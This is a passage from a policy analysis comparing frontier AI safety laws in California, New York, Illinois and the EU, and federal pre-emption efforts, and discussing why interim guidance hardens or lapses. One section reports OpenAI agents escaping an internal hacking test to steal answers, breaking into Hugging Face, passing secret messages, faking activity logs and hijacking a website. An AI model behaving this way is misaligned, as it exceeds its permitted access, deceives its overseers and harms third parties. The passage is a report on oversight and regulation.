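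### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. The law now closely resembles SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. IAPP calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy California. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and a new state office will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG.

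Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the audits that California and New York had dropped. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with its own framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Some duties, including whistleblower protection, start in 2027, and the fines match New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

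An auditor can find violations that a company has hidden and that would otherwise come to light only if an employee spoke up. But in Illinois, as under the EU's disinformation code, a company that promises less can pass its audit more easily.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because of the pacing problem. Defenders of guidance also cite the pacing problem, but Bailey uses it to support a statute that leaves the details to companies. This is a good argument for a first law, but it becomes weaker once the state has seen several years of frameworks and could say which practices work.

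### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU passed its binding AI Act before it published a voluntary code of practice. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code, published a month earlier, explains how they can do this. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

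The code's safety chapter also requires a framework, but it specifies the content in more detail than SB 53 does. Signatories must consider four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. They must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model when they bring it to market, and in most cases must also let independent outsiders evaluate the model.

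By September 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signing is useful evidence of compliance but does not guarantee it.

The Commission gave signatories a year to adjust and said it would treat those that had not implemented everything as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to impose fines. It can also demand documents, evaluate models, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

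| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who wrote the detailed standard | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, within limits set by the Act and, for signatories, the code |
| Compulsory outside check | None | State oversight office | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation in most cases, for signatories |
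| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

### A developer drops a safeguard

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue has promised to run a filter on any model that crosses its biological threshold. The filter blocks questions about making dangerous germs, but it also annoys paying customers who work in medicine. The developer's next model crosses the threshold, and the company releases it without the filter.

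If the promise was only a voluntary pledge, the company would probably face nothing worse than bad publicity. The FTC might have a deception case if the company was still advertising the filter, but a much weaker one if it had deleted the promise a week before the release.

Under SB 53, releasing the model without the filter while the framework still requires it is a violation, and the Attorney General does not have to prove that anyone was hurt or misled. If the company's published summary implied that the filter was running, that could be a second violation. The maximum fine for each violation is $1 million, which this company earns in less than half an hour, and the bad publicity would probably cost it more. The statute does not specify whether each day or each model counts as a separate violation, whereas NHTSA's crash reporting order sets a penalty for every day.

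The company could avoid the violation by changing its framework first. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval, and the justification wouldn't have to be a good one. It could apparently change its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and tell the public about the change weeks later. A court might refuse to let it rely on a version that nobody outside the company had seen, but the statute does not settle the point.

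Rewriting the framework would help a company much less in the EU. A signatory to the code has to give the AI Office the new version within five business days and still has to show that the model's risks are acceptable without the filter. If it leaves the code, the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks still applies. The Commission could order the company to restore a safeguard or take the model off the market, and could fine it up to $600 million. The Commission would first have to show that the company had breached the Act, and that the filter, or something equally effective, was needed. That could mean a long technical argument with a company that knows its model far better than the Commission does.

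### OpenAI's framework and the Midas Project

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against such a model deceiving or working against its developer, and OpenAI had not applied them.

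OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had intended those safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and it did not think this model could. It also said it was complying with the law. A representative of the Attorney General would not tell Fortune (2026) whether the state was investigating.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. Fortune quoted his summary of the law, which is that a company should "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

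OpenAI's explanation may well be true, since rules often turn out to be ambiguous. But a duty to follow a framework constrains a company very little if the company can also decide what its ambiguous rules mean. Under SB 53 a court would decide, but only if the Attorney General sued. The episode also gives every developer's lawyers a reason to remove specific safeguards from the next version of its framework, because OpenAI could not have faced this accusation if its own had been vaguer.

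### Incidents the law did not reach

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, disclosed a break-in involving more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Days later OpenAI said its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (KQED). Mission Local reports that the models had escaped an internal cybersecurity test and were trying to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack.

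On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that this event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, although it sounds like the sort of event an AI safety law would cover. Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta did not meet the threshold either.

The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, caused by tampering with model weights or by loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no reported loss came near $1 billion.

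Whether the fourth kind applies is less clear. It covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. According to METR, which investigated with another research group, Redwood Research, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The test they escaped was meant to measure hacking, and probably not deception, so the exclusion may not apply. The state could still conclude that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. But Snow spoke before the two groups published their findings in late August, so it would be reasonable for the office to look again.

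OpenAI might also have broken the law by not following its own safety framework, even if it had no duty to report the incident. A framework has to describe how the company manages models that get around oversight during internal use, and the company has to comply with it. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the hack and could ask whether OpenAI complied in June and July.

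Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. It had more ways to trigger a report and would have required yearly outside audits. METR and Redwood, by contrast, could examine only what OpenAI allowed. They looked at 18 days, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess whether its safeguards had worked. Newsom's office replied to critics that the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change.

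OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That requirement would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but it might not cover a model that took over a website without reading anything confidential. Mission Local describes a report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

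The amendment would be worth making even though OpenAI's motives may be mixed. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an expert who thinks stricter rules could protect the company's lead, since it can absorb costs that smaller competitors cannot. But if legislators attach the amendment to the duties of large developers, it would affect only companies with revenue above $500 million. A hacked company also has an interest in knowing who attacked it.

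Ziosi and colleagues also think that California needs to get enough information about serious incidents. If the point of SB 53 is to collect evidence for later laws, as they argue, near-miss reporting is the last thing the legislature should have cut, because a state that receives reports only of deaths and billion-dollar losses will learn about problems too late. The EU code is better on this point because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, though it is less clear how the code applies to a model that has not reached the market.

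### The federal campaign against state laws

All three state laws face federal opposition. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 against state regulation of AI after Congress had twice failed to pre-empt it. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. It also directed the FTC to explain when federal deception law overrides state rules, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. Officials named California, Colorado, Illinois and New York as the main targets.

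An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. The administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling to displace SB 53. The Justice Department could argue that one state is regulating the whole country's commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023 when it upheld California's rules on pork from other states. The department could also argue that forcing a company to publish its views on risk violates the First Amendment. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit relied on the First Amendment to block a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate controversial content. A safety framework looks more like a factual description of product safety, which states have more freedom to require, but the parts that make a company discuss speculative catastrophes would be easier to attack.

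SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The second exception could matter a good deal, because an agency might be able to use a contract to free a developer from part of the law without asking Congress.

States have kept regulating AI despite the order. Six months after Trump signed it, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were regulating more while Congress had stalled, although legislators had moved from broad bills to narrower ones. Illinois passed its audit requirement after the order. By July 2026, states had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

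The best argument for pre-emption is that a company selling AI across the country cannot easily track 150 laws. That argument is weak against the three frontier laws, because a developer can largely satisfy them with one framework. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

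In March 2026 the White House published its preferred national policy, which would be "minimally burdensome" and override state laws (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). A draft federal bill followed in June. Its provisions on frontier models closely track the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which describes pre-emption of state laws as a particularly sensitive issue. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute after the November elections, Londono expects the new Congress to want heavier regulation but to need a bill that can survive a presidential veto (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

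A federal law based on the state model would probably keep published frameworks and extend them to the whole country, which would be an improvement for people in the other 47 states. But New York was able to copy California, and Illinois to add audits, because nothing in federal law prevented them, and a broad pre-emption clause would end that. SB 53 already does the same thing on a smaller scale by barring California's cities from passing their own rules on catastrophic AI risk, so none of them can regulate it locally as Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA in 1977.

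## Why some interim guidance hardens and some lapses

Frontier safety frameworks went from voluntary documents to legal duties in about two years. A regulation for laboratory-developed tests took almost half a century, and a court then struck it down. The table below compares these and eleven other cases, giving the approximate number of years from the first voluntary text, or from the start of an agency's forbearance, to the first binding rule.

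| Case and starting year | Lever behind the guidance | What forced a change | Years to a binding rule | What became binding | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Research grants | Scientists' own warning | 2 | Containment rules for NIH-funded institutions | Rules for companies without NIH money |
| Laboratory-developed tests, 1976 | Device statute that the FDA thought covered them | Growth of the industry | 48 | A regulation, until a court vacated it in 2025 | Device rules for most tests |
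| Drones, 1981 (hobbyists) and 2007 (businesses) | Aviation statute | Congress's 2012 order to write a regulation | 34 and 9 | Registration, pilot tests, limits on flying | General rules for flights beyond the operator's sight |
| Nanomaterials, 2008 | Review of new chemicals only | Few companies volunteered | 9 | One report on each form of a material | Safety testing |
| US consumer privacy, 2012 | Deception cases against firms that adopted a code | Nothing | None | Nothing federal | All seven rights |
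| NIST Cybersecurity Framework, 2014 | Federal budgets, audits and contracts | Executive order in 2017 | 3 | Use by federal agencies | Use by most private firms |
| Automated vehicles, 2016 | Power over safety defects | NHTSA's lack of crash data | 5 | Crash reports | Safety self-assessments, a driving standard |
| EU disinformation code, 2018 | Pressure from the Commission | Digital Services Act | 5 | Duty to reduce risks, later audits of promises | Joining the code |
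| British online codes, 2020 | A promised statute | Online Safety Act | 4 | Safety duties, with Ofcom's codes as a safe harbour | The interim codes themselves |
| Canada's AI code, 2023 | A bill in Parliament | Nothing; the bill died in 2025 | None | Nothing | All 18 measures |
| AI pledges to the White House, 2023 | Defense Production Act | Biden's order | Under 1 | Reports on the largest models, until January 2025 | Testing, security of model weights |
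| Frontier safety frameworks, 2023 | State and EU legislation | EU AI Act, SB 53 | 2 | Publishing and following a framework | In US states, any particular safeguard |
| Australia's AI standard, 2024 | A promised statute | An OpenAI model's break-in | None yet | Nothing yet | All ten guardrails |

Eight of the thirteen cases have binding requirements in force today. For nanomaterials, automated vehicles and the American laws on frontier AI, those requirements mostly make companies disclose information. A reporting duty is easier to write than a safety standard because the regulator does not have to know what counts as safe.

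### Wu's defence of threats

In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, defends informal pressure on industries that are still changing fast. Most legal scholars treat informal pressure as an abuse or a way to avoid the courts. Wu uses "threat" to mean a warning letter, speech or private meeting in which officials specify the conduct they want and hint at action if they don't get it. An agency that writes a rule for a new industry has to guess about the future, and a bad guess may stay law for years. If the agency does nothing, it gives up public oversight while the industry is taking shape. Wu presents the threat as a third option, but finds it much harder to justify once an industry has settled.

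In one of Wu's examples, Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a speech in 2004 telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. The FCC had no rule requiring this. The next year it investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to end the investigation.

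Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, argues that Wu presents a false choice between a rule and inaction. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start writing a rule and abandon it. The FCC did ask for comments on whether it could enforce Powell's freedoms, but only in 2007. Brito also criticizes the letters the FTC sent in 2010 to 78 retailers it suspected of selling rayon clothing as "bamboo," because nothing in the letters suggested that the FTC had evidence against those retailers. Wu considers it an advantage that a letter can stop a practice before the agency knows the facts, but a retailer whose labels were accurate would disagree.

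Wu's argument is about what agencies should do, so the outcomes in the table cannot refute it. But Wu assumes that the facts become clearer while the agency waits, and this happened more in some cases than in others. Biologists learned a lot about recombinant DNA within five years, so NIH relaxed its rules. The EPA and NHTSA learned much less from their voluntary programmes. Waiting helps if someone is paid to study the risks. NIH was already funding the biologists' experiments, whereas a company selling a nanomaterial had little reason to study its hazards.

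### Cortez and the FDA's software policy

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), law professor Nathan Cortez replied to Wu with a case in which waiting went wrong. He argues that a cautious first position can "calcify" into a weak default, and that agencies often need a tragedy or other massive failure to change it.

In 1989 the FDA drafted a policy on which computer products it would regulate as medical devices and how, but it never finished the policy. Medical software multiplied and became more complex until the draft no longer addressed all the issues, and the agency withdrew it in 2005, according to FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019).

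The FDA's May 2005 guidance on what companies should submit about the software in their devices similarly stayed in place until June 2023, when the agency replaced it with *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*. When the FDA released a draft of the replacement in 2021, Bradley Merrill Thompson of the law firm Epstein Becker Green said that companies had in effect been without guidance for several years, because the agency no longer really followed the old version. Kim (2026) complains in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that the agency still assesses neural networks with billions of parameters through pathways designed for catheters and leg braces.

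Cortez's example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the FDA did write a binding rule on part of the subject. Mintz's *Coverage of FDA’s AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021) describes a study of software-related recalls from 1983 to 1991, which traced more than 90 percent of the failures to design errors. The FDA cited that study in 1996 when it issued a regulation requiring manufacturers of many devices to control their design process and validate their software. The unfinished policy left open which programs counted as devices, a question Congress partly settled in 2016.

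Cortez contrasts the FDA with the FCC, which followed its threats with binding rules, and recommends using threats only as a short prelude to such rules. But the FCC's rules did not last, because no clear statute supported them. The D.C. Circuit threw out an order against Comcast in 2010 because the FCC lacked the authority to issue it, and struck down most of the agency's formal rules in January 2014. Later commissions adopted new rules, repealed them and adopted them again, until another appeals court struck down the last set in January 2025.

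The long delays over laboratory tests, hobby drones and nanomaterials fit Cortez's account well, but the NIH guidelines fit it badly. They are fifty years old, yet NIH has revised them many times, helped by the amendment procedure it added in 1978 and a standing committee that debates changes. Guidance may become outdated mainly where nobody is responsible for updating it.

### What studies of voluntary programmes found

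The best-known statistical study concerns the American chemical industry. Its main trade association created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The companies set their own targets, as AI developers do in their safety frameworks, and assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

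King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme's members became cleaner. They used data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions, on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of business. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

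Large and well-known firms, and firms that polluted more than their peers, were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. The evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that membership made firms better, but it doesn't establish that the programme made them worse. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but only non-members sped up after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms outside it. They also warn that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, and they did not measure accidents.

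King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which is run by the owners of American nuclear plants. The institute twice gave the federal nuclear regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In a later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King lists the threat of regulation, pressure from campaign groups and impartial checks among the features of effective programmes. The chemical industry moved in that direction. By 2002 it had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle.

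Some companies improve without a rule because they want to prevent one. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model citizens who must spend time and money to win a law. If companies cut pollution enough on their own, the citizens decide that the remaining gain is not worth the effort. To test the idea, the researchers compared emissions of 17 toxic chemicals across American states from 1987 to 1992, using membership in the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council to measure the threat of regulation. States with more members per person had lower emissions for each dollar of manufacturing output.

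The researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution affects where environmentalists live, but their method relied partly on education levels and voting patterns, which could affect pollution in other ways. Still, the study is a reason not to treat every lapse as a failure. In the model, companies and citizens can both be better off than under a law, because they avoid the cost of fighting over it. The video game industry's age ratings are a plausible real example. Publishers created them to keep the government from intervening, according to *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI site.

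A later model, in Fleckinger and Glachant's *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (2010), gives less optimistic results. In it, self-regulation improves welfare if the government's only alternative is a mandatory rule, but reduces it if the government would settle for a voluntary agreement. In both models, companies improve because of a credible threat, and a company has little reason to improve if it knows that the worst outcome is another pledge.

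The broadest evidence for AI is Gutierrez and Marchant's count of 634 soft law programmes. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 90 percent of them date from 2017 to 2019, and that public bodies created 36 percent. Most were general, with recommendations, strategies and statements of principle making up 79 percent, and only 12 were voluntary bans or moratoria. A minority had a public enforcement mechanism, but even that might be nothing stronger than staff training. The database ends in 2019 and records only what each text contained, so it cannot show how many programmes later hardened.

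### Five possible causes

Existing statutory power lets an agency move fast once it decides to. NHTSA ordered crash reports without going to Congress, and Biden's order required some AI developers to report to the government within months of their pledges. But officials can leave a power unused for decades, as the FDA did with laboratory tests, or decline to use it, as the health secretary did with recombinant DNA. They can also find that they never had the power they need. The FDA ran a pilot that certified trustworthy software companies instead of reviewing each product. Cortez's *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* called the pilot's use of outside certifiers a genuine innovation, but the agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new legislation to go further.

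Control of money or contracts produced two of the fastest results in the table without a statute. NIH bound its grantees within two years of the scientists' letter, and the White House bound federal agencies to the cybersecurity framework three years after its publication. The rules did not reach anyone outside that funding. Within that limit, control of money or contracts explains the cases better than any other factor.

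Among the causes of hardening, Cortez emphasizes visible accidents, but the record is mixed. Bhopal led the chemical industry to create Responsible Care, but it also helped persuade Congress to pass the 1986 law behind the Toxic Release Inventory. The Tempe crash did not lead NHTSA to make safety assessments compulsory, and the agency's crash reporting order came three years later. Australia's government had already promised national AI standards in July 2026, but it announced a frontier safety regulator only after learning of the break-in. The recombinant DNA guidelines, the regulation for commercial drones and the cybersecurity framework all acquired force without a disaster. An accident probably matters most where officials already have a power or a draft they can use while people are still paying attention.

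Naming a successor does little to ensure that it arrives. Britain's interim codes, Canada's AI code, Australia's standard and the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights all pointed to a future law, and only Britain's arrived. The British government could count on a majority in Parliament, while the Obama administration faced a hostile Congress. A deadline helps more, but only when a legislature sets it for an agency, because nobody can hold a legislature to a deadline. Ofcom submitted its first draft codes within the time that Parliament allowed, and the FAA published its proposal for longer drone flights, though almost a year late.

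Companies sometimes ask for one rule because they dislike having many, as OpenAI did when it endorsed the three state laws on frontier AI as a national standard. In the United States, such requests have seldom led to a statute. Companies want a federal law that overrides state rules, and the people who wrote or rely on those rules object. Arguments over this pre-emption helped to stop the recombinant DNA bill of 1978 and the privacy draft of 2015, and they now complicate the federal AI bill.

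Drone companies needed a regulation before they could operate freely, because the FAA treated commercial flights as forbidden without its approval. Companies selling nanomaterials or apps could already do most of what they wanted, and a rule could only restrict them. Whether an activity is allowed or forbidden by default during the interim period may therefore matter as much as any of the five causes, because it determines whether the industry lobbies for or against a rule.

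### What thirteen chosen cases cannot prove

These cases are in the table because they hardened, lapsed in public or lasted so long that people wrote about them. Most guidance does none of these things, and a study of only famous cases would miss a document that a few companies followed for three years before everyone forgot it.

The table cannot show how often guidance hardens, how long a typical interim period lasts, or whether any lever makes hardening more likely. The NIH guidelines and the cybersecurity framework both had money behind them, but there may be dozens of funding conditions that agencies never enforced. The cases also influenced one another. Canada's code came after the White House pledges and covered similar ground, and New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, so the four AI rows are closer to two or three independent observations.

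The recent cases are also unfinished. Canada's code is only three years old, while the FAA and the EPA each took nine years to issue binding rules for businesses. A table drawn up in 2010 would have listed commercial drones and nanomaterials as failures.

A few conclusions still hold, because one counterexample disproves a universal claim. Statutory power does not always lead to a binding rule, an accident is not always necessary, and a named successor does not guarantee anything. To go further, a researcher would need to follow every guidance document that several agencies issued in a given year, such as 2005, to the present. The list of 67 documents that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew in 2025 would be a useful start, although it leaves out the documents that the bureau chose not to withdraw.

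Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, argues that soft law should be judged against what would otherwise have existed, which in many cases may be nothing. That standard is fair for consumer privacy in 2012. It is less fair where a government set aside a binding proposal and offered guidance instead, as Australia did.

### Binding rules that are meant to be temporary

Governments can also make a rule that binds immediately but they expect to replace. China did this for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and issued the final Interim Measures with six other agencies in July. The measures took effect on 15 August.

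The measures cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, label generated images and video, and handle users' complaints. Any service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Officials can punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity and data, and can order a company to suspend its service.

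The agencies changed the text a good deal in the three months after the draft appeared. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. In the final version, the agencies asked them to take effective steps to improve the data. They also exempted research and internal systems that the public cannot use, and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content.

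China showed that binding rules on AI need not take years. But the agencies could move quickly partly because they did not need a new statute and faced little risk that a court would overturn their work. The measures also require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", so moving quickly served censorship as well as safety. Although the measures are called "interim", they have no expiry date and nobody has to replace them.

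American agencies have a similar tool in the interim final rule, which can take effect at once if the agency has good cause, with public comment afterwards. The FAA used one for drone registration in December 2015. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule for hobbyists because of section 336, not because the agency had skipped prior comment. But courts usually read the good cause exception narrowly, and it is hard to invoke for a technology that officials have watched for years.

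A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. The recombinant DNA bill of 1978 would have lasted two years, and NHTSA's current crash reporting order lasts three. Cortez's timed rules likewise let an agency that fears a mistake limit how long the mistake will last. The Cicero Institute's *Confronting Regulatory Inertia* calls for automatic sunsets for a different reason, to remove regulations whose benefits nobody can demonstrate.

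Unlike guidance, a rule with an expiry date forces a decision, which can be to keep the rule or to let it end. Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent. It gave the 1994 ban on assault weapons ten years and let it end. Opponents of a temporary rule can end it without a repeal vote by blocking its renewal, which is easy in a divided legislature. NIH's plan for replacing its guidelines avoids the risk of a lapse because the old ones stay in force until the new policy takes effect.
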